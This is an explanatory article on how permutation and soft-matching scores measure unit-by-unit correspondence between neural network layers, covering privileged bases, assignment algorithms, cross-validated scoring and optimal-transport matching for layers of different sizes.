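# Permutation and soft-matching scores: how unit-by-unit correspondence between neural networks is measured and tested against chance

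## What it means for two networks to have matching units

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers made up of units. A unit is one coordinate of a layer, such as a single neuron, one channel of a convolutional layer (a filter that slides across an image), or one dimension of the hidden state in a language model. Permutation and soft-matching scores measure how closely the units of one network correspond to those of another. They pair units across the two networks and measure how similarly the two members of each pair respond to the same inputs.

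Two networks with the same design and training data usually end up about equally good at a task, even when they start from different random weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks closely modelled on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, each from its own random start. Their accuracies on a validation set of photographs all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. These similar accuracies don't show whether the networks learned the same features, meaning the same properties of the images, or four different sets of features that work equally well.

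### The response matrix

The responses of a layer's N units to M network inputs, such as photographs or sentences, form a table with M rows and N columns called the layer's response matrix, X. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input. Each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs and is called that unit's tuning curve.

The term "tuning curve" comes from neuroscience, where it originally meant a plot of a cell's response against a property such as orientation. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond selectively to edges at particular orientations. The inputs to a network can be a thousand unrelated photographs with no such scale to order them, as long as both networks receive the same ones and the rows of both matrices follow the same order. A column can also hold the responses of a voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain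 scan, so the same arithmetic can compare a network with a brain. In a convolutional layer, each channel gives a response at every position in the image, and Li and colleagues treated each position as a separate sample.

Two units may respond to the same things on different scales, one running from 0 to 1 and the other from 20 to 70. To remove the difference, subtract from each column its own mean, then divide the column by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Call the resulting columns $x_i$ for unit i of the first network and $y_j$ for unit j of the second. Their inner product,

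$$x_i^\top y_j = \sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{mi}\, y_{mj},$$

is then exactly the Pearson correlation between the two units. It equals 1 when one unit's responses are a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other's, 0 when there is no linear relation between them, and −1 when one is an upside-down copy of the other. (A unit that gives the same response to every input has length zero after centring, so it has no correlation with anything.)

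### Reordering the units and rotating the axes

The order of the units in a layer carries no information. If units 3 and 7 are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. A layer of N units has N! equivalent orderings, and nothing in training favours one over another. Comparing unit 3 of one network with unit 3 of another is therefore pointless, and a fair measure of similarity must give the same score however the units are ordered.

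Rotation is a more drastic change. Think of each row of X as a point in a space with N dimensions, so that M inputs give a cloud of M points. The native basis of this space is the coordinate system in which each axis is one actual unit. One can keep the cloud rigid and turn the axes instead. In matrix terms this means replacing X by XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, one that satisfies $QQ^\top = I$. (Orthogonal matrices include reflections, and "rotation" covers those too unless stated otherwise.) For any two rows r and s,

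$$\|(r-s)Q\|^2 = (r-s)\,QQ^\top (r-s)^\top = \|r-s\|^2,$$

so every distance between inputs stays as it was. The columns do not. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the old ones.

For example, if unit A responds to vertical edges and unit B to horizontal ones, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new axes (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B | (A + B)/√2 | (B − A)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
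| Vertical edge | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between any two images is the same in both coordinate systems. The vertical and horizontal edges, for example, are 1.41 apart in each. Both pairs of columns distinguish the four images equally well. But neither A nor B has a copy among the new columns, because a copy would have a correlation of 1 and each old unit correlates with each new one at 0.71 or −0.71.

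Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate the same point with three neurons that respond to a stimulus varying along one dimension. As the stimulus changes, their responses trace a curve through three-dimensional space. Rotating the curve preserves its shape, but the tuning curves read off the axes after the rotation look nothing like the originals.

With two units, the mixtures are still fairly easy to describe as the total amount of edge and horizontal minus vertical. In a real layer, most mixtures have no such simple description. Khosla and Williams took the 64 filters in the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each filter is a colour patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and many show the striped pattern of an edge detector, as first-layer filters in image networks usually do. After a random rotation, each patch was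 a blend of all 64, and hardly any trace of edge detectors remained. A first-layer unit's response, before any nonlinear step, is a weighted sum of pixels, so rotating the filters is the same as rotating the responses. A measure that depends only on distances between the responses to different inputs treats the two sets of filters as identical.

### Two hypotheses about separately trained networks

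Khosla and Williams describe two rival hypotheses. The convergent basis hypothesis holds that networks trained from different initial weights arrive at similar tuning curves, so an edge detector in one network tends to have a counterpart in the other. The arbitrary basis hypothesis holds that the networks arrive at similar geometry, but each network's axes are rotated arbitrarily.

The arbitrary basis hypothesis has a simple argument behind it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the smallest case, a network of two layers with no nonlinear step, which computes $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Rotate the first layer's output by an orthogonal matrix O and let the second layer's weights absorb the inverse:

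$$f(x) = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

Changing O does not change the network's output for any input. A first-layer unit in such a network could represent nearly anything, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that convolutional networks trained independently on the same data lined up well after an orthogonal transformation was used to align one with the other. This shows that the networks share geometry, but not that their axes are arbitrary, although people may take it as support for that view. Reordering units is itself an orthogonal transformation, so two networks with identical units in a different order would pass the same test perfectly.

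Randomly rotating one network's axes can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the axes are arbitrary, the two networks' units should match no better in the native basis than after the rotation, but if the networks converge on the same units, the rotation should make the match worse. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an intermediate result for language models.

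The same dispute exists about brains. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) observe in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists increasingly analyse the geometry of whole populations of neurons and disregard what each neuron is tuned to. They ask whether the tuning really is irrelevant.

Whether a network's units define arbitrary axes matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. Researchers sometimes examine single units and sometimes examine directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. If the axes are arbitrary, a single unit reveals no more than a random direction would. Otherwise, methods that ignore the axes discard part of the structure.

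### Three things "privileged" can mean

Researchers often frame this question as whether a network has a privileged basis, or privileged axes. Different authors use "privileged" to make different claims, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something in the network's architecture makes its axes special. This is usually an activation function, a nonlinear step that acts on each unit separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. In the table above, it leaves units A and B unchanged because they are never negative. In the rotated columns, it changes the −0.71 in the first row to 0, which shrinks the distance between the vertical and the horizontal edge from 1.41 to 0.71. Because the ReLU affects the two coordinate systems differently, the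 next layer can no longer simply undo the rotation as it could in the linear network.

By this criterion, the neurons of convolutional networks form a privileged basis. The neurons in the MLP blocks of a transformer, the design behind most language models, also form one, because those blocks apply such a function to each neuron. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, don't have a privileged basis, because one can multiply them by any invertible matrix and adjust the following weights to compensate. The transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, doesn't have one either.

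The distinction can have large practical effects. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. On subject-verb agreement, circuits built from MLP neurons just after the nonlinear step were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the same blocks' final output, which is one linear map later. They hypothesise that the nonlinear step causes the difference.

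An axis within a network can be special even when the architecture does not single it out. A transformer's architecture gives no special status to the coordinates of the residual stream, so they should be interchangeable with any others, but in trained models they are not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

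In a different sense, based on recurrence, an axis is privileged if separately trained networks, or a network and a brain, repeatedly develop it. The convergent basis hypothesis concerns this sense, which is also what writers on matching scores normally mean by "privileged axes". *Contravariance Theory* (2026), for example, uses the phrase for units, filters or voxels whose tuning lines up systematically across systems. It reserves "strong alignment" for this kind of agreement and uses "weak alignment" for agreement up to a linear map.

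A network's performance can depend on axes that other networks don't share. Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's responses in a trained image classifier just before the nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell substantially, and retraining did not restore it. But when they compared networks trained from different random starts, they found no single common basis. They concluded that more than one basis works, but many do not.

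An axis may also be privileged in the sense that it tracks something people can name, such as a curve in an image, the sentiment of a sentence or whether a noun is plural. de Varda and colleagues separate this claim about content from the claim about recurrence, and point out that the two need different evidence. Testing for recurrence requires only a second network, while testing for content requires an outside label to compare the unit with.

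Even when a network's design privileges a basis, the individual axes may not represent anything nameable. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them to directions that are not quite perpendicular. The features then cannot all have their own axes, and Elhage and colleagues stress that a nonlinear step encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

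Polysemantic units can recur across networks. If a unit in one network responds to both cats and cars, a unit in another may respond to the same mixture, and their correlation would be high even if nobody could explain the mixture. Khosla and Williams note that most units in hidden layers have no evident meaning but still contribute to performance. They see an advantage in matching scores because the comparison needs no labels.

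## One-to-one matching and the permutation score

Li and colleagues made the first attempt to pair units across separately trained image networks. Each of their four networks has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96 channels in the first and between 256 and 384 in the others. They ran ImageNet's validation images through two of the networks, Net1 and Net2, and correlated every channel of a layer in Net1 with every channel of the same layer in Net2. For conv1, this gives a 96-by-96 table.

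They picked partners from the table in two ways. In semi-matching, each unit of Net1 is paired with the unit of Net2 that has the highest correlation in its row, so a unit of Net2 may have several partners or none. In one-to-one matching, every unit has exactly one partner, and they looked for the pairing with the largest total correlation. The average correlation from semi-matching is always at least as high as that from one-to-one matching, because semi-matching maximises the same sum without the restriction.

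The share of Net1's units that correlated above 0.5 with at least one unit in Net2 fell steeply with depth until the last convolutional layer, where it rose slightly.

| Layer | Channels | Units with a partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a modest standard. At that level, a linear prediction of one unit from the other accounts for only a quarter of the variance in its responses. (Li and colleagues also describe conv5 as one of the best-matched layers, which is hard to square with these counts, since conv2 and conv3 both do better.)

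Within conv1, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. To see what each unit responded to, the team displayed the image patch that activated it most strongly. The units in the best pairs responded to almost identical patterns. For the worst-matched units, no single unit in the other network was a real counterpart.

For most units, especially the well-matched ones, the two methods chose the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. Suppose Net1 covers the variety of human faces with six units and Net2 with five. Five of Net1's units can pair with Net2's face units, but the sixth must pair with a leftover unit, which may have nothing to do with faces.

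Correlation only detects linear relations, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's response reduces uncertainty about the other's:

$$I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is zero when the two units are statistically independent, and it also detects nonlinear relationships. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 60,000 randomly chosen responses, sorted into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for responses at or near zero. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same when mutual information replaced correlation. Correlation seems to have missed little, and later work has mostly kept using it.

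A unit without a good partner could be unique to its network, or the other network could spread the same information over a few units. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In conv1, an average of 4.7 units gave a fairly good prediction, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In conv2, an average of 2.5 units gave an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372. So in the first two layers, many of the units that fail one-to-one matching correspond to a small group of units. Predictions for conv3 to conv5 were poor even without the penalty, for reasons Li and colleagues could not explain, so it remains unclear which case accounts for the low counts in those layers.

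### The distance and the score

Take two layers with N units each. (Layers of unequal size need the soft matching of the next section.) A permutation matrix P is a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying the response matrix Y by P changes the order of Y's columns and nothing else. Khosla and Williams define the one-to-one matching distance as

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{P}\,\|X - YP\|,$$

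where the minimum runs over all permutation matrices and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is zero exactly when the two layers have the same tuning curves in a different order. If P could be any orthogonal matrix, the same formula would give the Procrustes distance, which allows rotations.

The permutation score comes from the same pairing. Write σ(i) for the partner of unit i. When every column has mean zero and length 1, a pair contributes

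$$\|x_i - y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i^\top y_{\sigma(i)}$$

to the squared distance, and the last product is the correlation between the two units. Summing over all N pairs gives

$$d^2 = 2N(1-s), \qquad s = \max_{\sigma}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^\top y_{\sigma(i)}.$$

The permutation score s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. The pairing that minimises the distance also maximises the score, and a score of 1 corresponds to a distance of 0.

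This equivalence depends on rescaling each column separately. With raw responses, or with a matrix rescaled only as a whole, units with large responses dominate the distance. The pairing may then match a few of those units well and many units with small responses poorly, and it need not be the pairing with the highest average correlation.

Some researchers prefer the distance because it is a metric in the mathematical sense, as Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) show in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. It is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. The proof takes one line. Let P₁ be the best reordering of Y to fit X, and P₂ the best reordering of Z to fit Y. Doing one reordering after the other is itself a reordering, so

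$$d(X,Z) \le \|X - ZP_2P_1\| \le \|X - YP_1\| + \|(Y - ZP_2)P_1\| = d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).$$

The last step works because reordering columns leaves the length of a matrix unchanged. Methods that sort networks into clusters rely on this property and can give wrong results with a measure that lacks it. The score is easier to interpret because it is an average correlation.

### A worked example

Here are the correlations between a layer X and a layer Y, each with three units.

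| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $x_2$ | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $x_3$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Semi-matching takes the largest number in each row. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ match $y_1$, at 0.90 and 0.85, and $x_3$ matches $y_3$ at 0.40. The score is the average, (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.40)/3 = 0.717, which measures how similar the units of X are, on average, to their best matches in Y. No unit of X matches $y_2$, so the score would be the same if $y_2$ were pure noise.

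The score also depends on which network one starts from. Taking the largest number in each column instead gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, which average 0.70. When de Varda and colleagues compare two language models by semi-matching, they compute the score in both directions and average the two.

For one-to-one matching there are 3! = 6 possible pairings.

| Partner of $x_1$ | Partner of $x_2$ | Partner of $x_3$ | Total | Average |
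|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | 1.50 | 0.500 |
| $y_1$ | $y_3$ | $y_2$ | 1.30 | 0.433 |
| $y_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_3$ | 2.05 | 0.683 |
| $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | 1.25 | 0.417 |
| $y_3$ | $y_2$ | $y_1$ | 0.40 | 0.133 |

The permutation score is 0.683. The best pairing matches $x_1$ with $y_2$ instead of $y_1$, its best match, which lowers its match value by 0.10. This leaves $y_1$ for $x_2$, whose next-best option is only 0.20. The score measures how well the two layers correspond as complete sets, and it is 0.033 lower than the semi-matching score because two units cannot share a partner. It is the same whichever layer one starts from.

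A third procedure, greedy pairing, pairs the two units with the largest correlation in the table, removes their row and column, and repeats. It first pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$ at 0.90. The largest remaining correlation is 0.40, between $x_3$ and $y_3$, which leaves $x_2$ paired with $y_2$ at 0.20. The average is 0.50. The two layers are the same as before, so the drop from 0.683 to 0.50 comes entirely from the poor search. A greedy score is a lower bound on the permutation score, so a low one is weak evidence that the units differ.

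These averages don't show how much the individual correlations vary. Under the best pairing, the correlations are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.40, so two units of X have close counterparts and one does not. Another pair of layers could have the same average, 0.683, with three moderate matches. This is why Li and colleagues plotted the correlation of every pair as well as the average for each layer.

### Finding the best pairing

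Trying every pairing is feasible for three units, but a real layer has too many. Conv1 has only 96 channels, which can be paired in 96!, or about 10¹⁵⁰, ways. The problem's structure makes this search unnecessary.

The solution can first be allowed to range more widely than permutation matrices. P can be any table of non-negative numbers in which each row and each column adds up to 1. Such a table, called doubly stochastic, can split a unit's match among several partners. Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods. Each unit of X is a warehouse with one load to send, each unit of Y is a warehouse that must receive exactly one load, and the cost of a shipment depends on how far apart the two units' tuning curves are. A warehouse may split its load if that lowers the total cost.

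Splitting units' matches across several partners never gives a higher total correlation than the best one-to-one matching. A split matching is described by a doubly stochastic matrix P, and the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem states that every such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. The total correlation is a sum of the entries of P, each multiplied by a fixed number, so the total for P is the same weighted average of the permutations' totals. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one of those permutations has a total as high as P's.

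In the example, suppose we split each of $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and match $x_3$ entirely to $y_3$. This is an equal mixture of the first and third pairings in the list of six. Its total is 1.775, midway between their totals of 1.50 and 2.05. Moving all the weight to the better pairing raises the total to 2.05. If two pairings tie for the best total, any mixture of them has the same total, so the score doesn't change.

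Allowing splits turns the search through separate pairings into a linear program, a problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Efficient methods for solving linear programs have existed for decades, and there are even faster methods specifically for this one, called the linear assignment problem.

The best-known method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation is the Hungarian algorithm. It assigns a number to each row and column of the table so that every correlation is at most the sum of its row's and column's numbers. A one-to-one pairing uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until some pairing's total equals their sum, which proves that no other pairing has a higher total.

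In the example, we can use the row numbers 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40 and the column numbers 0.10, 0 and 0. The entry for $x_1$ and $y_1$ is 0.90, which equals the sum of its row and column numbers, 0.80 + 0.10, and none of the other eight entries exceeds its own sum. The six numbers add up to 2.05, so no pairing can have a higher total. Pairing $x_1$ with $y_2$, $x_2$ with $y_1$ and $x_3$ with $y_3$ reaches this total, so there is no need to check the other five pairings.

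Williams and colleagues use a related algorithm by Jonker and Volgenant, whose running time grows as N³. Computing the table of correlations from M inputs takes time proportional to MN², so the total is of order MN² + N³. For 96 channels, N³ is less than a million. (Li and colleagues cite the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step. On its own, that algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs and ignores how strong they are, so it does not solve the weighted problem.)

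Researchers also solve the assignment problem to match units by their weights before merging two networks into one. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that matching the weights of all layers at once is NP-hard and that the available methods only approximate the best solution.

### Signed or absolute correlation

Two groups can compare the same pair of layers with the same algorithm and report different scores because they treat negative correlations differently. In the worked example, reversing the sign of $y_3$'s responses changes its correlation with $x_3$ to −0.40. The best one-to-one pairing stays the same, but its average correlation falls from 0.683 to 0.417. If the units are matched on absolute correlation instead, the score stays at 0.683.

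Li and colleagues use signed correlation, as does *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), which applies semi-matching. De Varda and colleagues use absolute correlation, as does *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which matches features from different models one-to-one by their responses to 13,383 short segments of the television series *Friends*.

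Whether a reversed sign should count against a match depends on the layer. Where the next step is linear, its weights can undo a reversed sign just as they can undo a rotation, so penalizing the sign would be unfair. For this reason, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm to remove differences in both order and sign.

After a ReLU, a unit's responses are never negative, so the other network cannot contain a sign-reversed copy of it. It can still contain a unit that is active whenever the first is inactive. For example, one might respond to images with an edge and the other to images without one. Their correlation could be close to −1, and a linear readout could use either, but they are hardly the same feature detector. Signed correlation therefore seems the better choice for a claim that two networks have developed the same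 units.

Absolute correlation also gives each unit more possible strong matches, since a strongly negative correlation counts as one. Scores based on signed and absolute correlation are therefore not comparable, and each needs a chance level computed with the same type of correlation.

### Scoring on inputs that did not choose the pairing

An assignment algorithm picks the pairs with the highest correlations on the inputs it is given. Some of those correlations are high partly by chance, particularly when there are many candidate units and few inputs. Averaging the correlations over the same inputs therefore inflates the score.

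The remedy is to choose the pairing on one set of inputs and compute the correlations on another. For most comparisons, De Varda and colleagues use 60% of their inputs as a matching set, 20% as a test set, and the remaining 20% to tune a separate analysis. Since they match on absolute correlation, they also record the sign of each pair's correlation in the matching set and multiply the test correlation by it. A pair that correlates at −0.6 in the matching set and −0.5 in the test set contributes +0.5 to the score. If the test correlation is +0.1 instead, the relation has reversed, and the pair contributes −0.1.

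Some of de Varda and colleagues' inputs are pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They keep both sentences of a pair on the same side of the split, because the test would hardly be independent if one were used to match units and the other to score the matches.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, used five-fold cross-validation for the permutation score. They divided the images into five parts, held out each part in turn for scoring, and averaged the five results. To check whether a few extreme responses were driving the scores, they also replaced the Pearson correlation with Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the responses. The results were nearly identical.

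Some studies don't hold inputs out. Li and colleagues chose and evaluated their pairs on the same validation images. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* also reports its alignments in-sample, on data the models had seen in training. Instead of a correlation, it measures the distance that remains between the two networks' responses to each input after alignment. In-sample scores can still be informative, but the baseline must be chosen so that the chance level reflects the same amount of luck.

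### Reducing a convolutional channel to one number

If a convolutional layer has c channels, each with a response map h positions high and w wide, it produces h × w × c numbers per image. There are at least three ways to turn these into a response matrix.

| Treatment | What counts as a unit | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten everything | one channel at one position | M | hwc |
| Pool the positions | one channel | Mhw | c |
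| Keep one pixel | one channel | M | c |

Flattening is the most literal option and usually the worst. In the networks of Li and colleagues, each conv1 channel is a map of 55 by 55 positions, so flattening turns 96 channels into 290,400 units and increases the N³ part of the running time by a factor of about 28 billion. Flattening also discards the layout of the image, because the matching can pair one channel's top-left corner with another channel's bottom-right.

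Li and colleagues treated each position as a separate sample, and Williams and colleagues recommend the same for their distances. The matching problem then has only as many units as there are channels, but the correlations take longer to compute because there are h × w times as many samples.

Kapoor and colleagues keep only the central pixel of each map, which reduces the computation further. However, two channels may detect the same pattern a pixel or two apart, and their correlation at the centre would then be low. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may underestimate alignment for this reason. They rely on an earlier result from Williams and colleagues, who tried all possible shifts between pairs of convolutional layers and found that the best shift was typically close to zero.

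Kapoor and colleagues repeated their comparisons with a randomly chosen pixel instead of the central one, and the pattern across layers was effectively unchanged, so the centre of the image is probably not a special case. This is weaker evidence about displacement, because a score based on any single pixel can still miss a match between two channels that respond at slightly different positions.

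## Soft and partial matching for networks of different sizes

One-to-one matching requires two layers with the same number of units, but many layers that researchers want to compare differ in size. One image classifier may have 64 channels in a layer where another has 512. Brains also vary. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two, so no one-to-one pairing can include every neuron from both.

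Khosla and Williams handle layers of different sizes by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners. In the shipping picture of one-to-one matching, every warehouse sends or receives exactly one load. Under soft matching, each of the $N_x$ units of X holds $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each of the $N_y$ units of Y must receive $1/N_y$. Both layers then have a total weight of 1, whatever their sizes, and the goal is again to find the cheapest way to ship everything.

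### The plan, the distance and the score

A transport plan P is a table with a row for each unit of X and a column for each unit of Y. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that goes from unit i to unit j. A valid plan satisfies

$$P_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j} P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_x}\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i} P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_y}\ \text{ for every } j.$$

The soft-matching distance is the square root of the lowest total cost, where the cost of moving weight is the squared distance between the two tuning curves:

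$$d_T(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2}.$$

When the columns have mean zero and length 1, the soft-matching score is the highest average correlation that any valid plan can reach:

$$s_T(X,Y)=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j.$$

Suppose X has two units, an edge detector and a colour detector, while Y has two identical edge detectors and one colour detector. Units of the same kind correlate at 1 and units of different kinds at 0. One of the best plans is as follows.

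| | $y_1$ (edge) | $y_2$ (edge) | $y_3$ (colour) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (edge) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ (colour) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Column total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The edge detector in X has a weight of 1/2, but the two in Y have a combined weight of 2/3, so the remaining 1/6 has to come from X's colour detector. The score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Both layers contain the same kinds of unit, and the score is below 1 only because the proportions differ. If Y had two edge detectors and two colour detectors, the score would be 1.

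Duplicating units until both layers are the same size, and then matching them one-to-one, gives the same answer as soft matching. Three copies of each of X's two units and two copies of each of Y's three units give both layers six units, and five of the six matched pairs are perfect. This works for any two sizes, because splitting a unit's weight among several partners doesn't improve the match once the layers are equally large.

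Soft matching can concentrate its weight on relatively few pairs of units, because transport problems always have an optimal plan with at most $N_x+N_y-1$ non-zero entries. For layers of 64 and 512 units, that limit is 575 of the 32,768 entries. Because 512 is a multiple of 64, there is also a simpler optimal plan, in which each of the 512 units has one partner and each of the 64 has eight.

### Why one plan gives both numbers

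Expanding the squared distances splits the cost of a plan into three parts:

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\|x_i-y_j\|^2=\frac{1}{N_x}\sum_i\|x_i\|^2+\frac{1}{N_y}\sum_j\|y_j\|^2-2\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j.$$

The first two parts are the same for every valid plan, because the row and column totals of P are fixed. Only the last part can change, so the plan with the lowest cost is also the plan with the highest average correlation. When every column has length 1, the first two parts both equal 1, which leaves

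$$d_T^2=2(1-s_T).$$

The edge and colour layers, with a score of 5/6, are therefore √(1/3), or about 0.58, apart.

When both layers have N units, every row and column of P sums to 1/N, so some optimal plan is a permutation matrix divided by N. The squared soft-matching distance is then the squared one-to-one distance divided by N, so the soft-matching distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N. The soft-matching score equals the permutation score. Dividing by √N also makes distances between large layers comparable with distances between small ones, since the one-to-one distance grows with the number of pairs.

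### A distance between clouds of tuning curves

A tuning curve is a point in a space with M dimensions, one for each input. A layer is a cloud of such points, each carrying an equal share of the weight. One cloud can be turned into another by moving weight, and each way of doing so has a total, which is the sum of each piece of weight times the squared distance it travels. The 2-Wasserstein distance between the clouds is the square root of the smallest possible total. $d_T$ is defined as this distance, so all known results about the 2-Wasserstein distance apply to soft matching.

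In particular, $d_T$ is symmetric, because running a plan backwards costs the same. It also obeys the triangle inequality. Let P be the cheapest plan from X to Y, and Q the cheapest from Y to Z. Now send X's weight to Z by way of Y. The amount that travels from $x_i$ through $y_j$ to $z_k$ is

$$w_{ijk}=N_y\,P_{ij}\,Q_{jk}.$$

Adding these amounts over j gives a valid plan from X to Z, although there may be a cheaper one. Hence

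$$d_T(X,Z)\le\sqrt{\sum_{i,j,k}w_{ijk}\|x_i-z_k\|^2}\le\sqrt{\sum_{i,j,k}w_{ijk}\|x_i-y_j\|^2}+\sqrt{\sum_{i,j,k}w_{ijk}\|y_j-z_k\|^2},$$

and the last two terms are $d_T(X,Y)$ and $d_T(Y,Z)$. The second step is the ordinary triangle inequality, applied to weighted lists of numbers.

A distance of zero means that the two clouds are identical as distributions, which is slightly weaker than the layers being identical. For example, the distance between a layer and a copy of it in which every unit appears twice is zero. This seems reasonable for comparing tuning, but it means that the distance depends only on a network's mixture of units and not on its size.

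Khosla and Williams find the plan with the network simplex algorithm, a method for linear programs of this type, as implemented in the Python Optimal Transport library. The running time for two layers of n units each grows as n³ log n, so doubling the size of both layers makes the computation take a little more than eight times as long.

### Three networks that separate the methods

Semi-matching also accepts layers of different sizes, since it matches each unit of X to the most correlated unit in Y. Khosla and Williams use a small example to show the problem with semi-matching. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X has anything in common with any unit of Y. Network Z has six units, which are copies of the three in X and the three in Y.

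They compare soft matching with semi-matching and with rectangular assignment, which gives every unit of the smaller layer its own partner in the larger one and leaves the larger layer's remaining units unmatched.

| Comparison | Semi-matching | Rectangular assignment | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X with Z | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y with Z | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

(Khosla and Williams scale these tuning curves to length 1 but don't subtract their means, so the entries are strictly cosines.)

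Under semi-matching, X and Y each match Z perfectly but have nothing in common with each other. The formula above gives a distance of 1.41 between X and Y, although each is at distance 0 from Z, which breaks the triangle inequality. Soft matching avoids this because it has to use every unit in Z. Each unit in Z can accept only 1/6 of the weight, so X can send 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 to its own copies, and the other half must go to units that don't resemble its own.

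Semi-matching in the other direction, from Z to X, gives 0.5, because half of Z's units have a perfect match in X and the other half have none. Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric score of 0.75, which doesn't show that only half of Z's units have a counterpart in X.

Rectangular assignment prevents two units from sharing a partner, but it shares semi-matching's main weakness, a bias towards wide layers. A wide layer has so many units that almost any narrow layer can be matched well to it, and the unmatched units don't lower the score. Khosla and Williams also object that the score is undefined when X is the larger layer, but this is less serious because always assigning the smaller layer to the larger one fixes it.

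Still, the two rejected methods are correct to give a score of 1 if the question is whether Z contains everything in X. Soft matching instead measures how alike the two layers are as wholes, which limits the score when one layer is much larger. Suppose a layer of 512 units includes perfect copies of all 64 units of a smaller layer, and its other 448 units are unrelated to them. The copies can receive only 64/512 of the weight, so the score is 0.125. A low soft-matching score between layers of very different sizes is therefore poor evidence that the smaller layer's units lack counterparts.

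### Can the score be negative?

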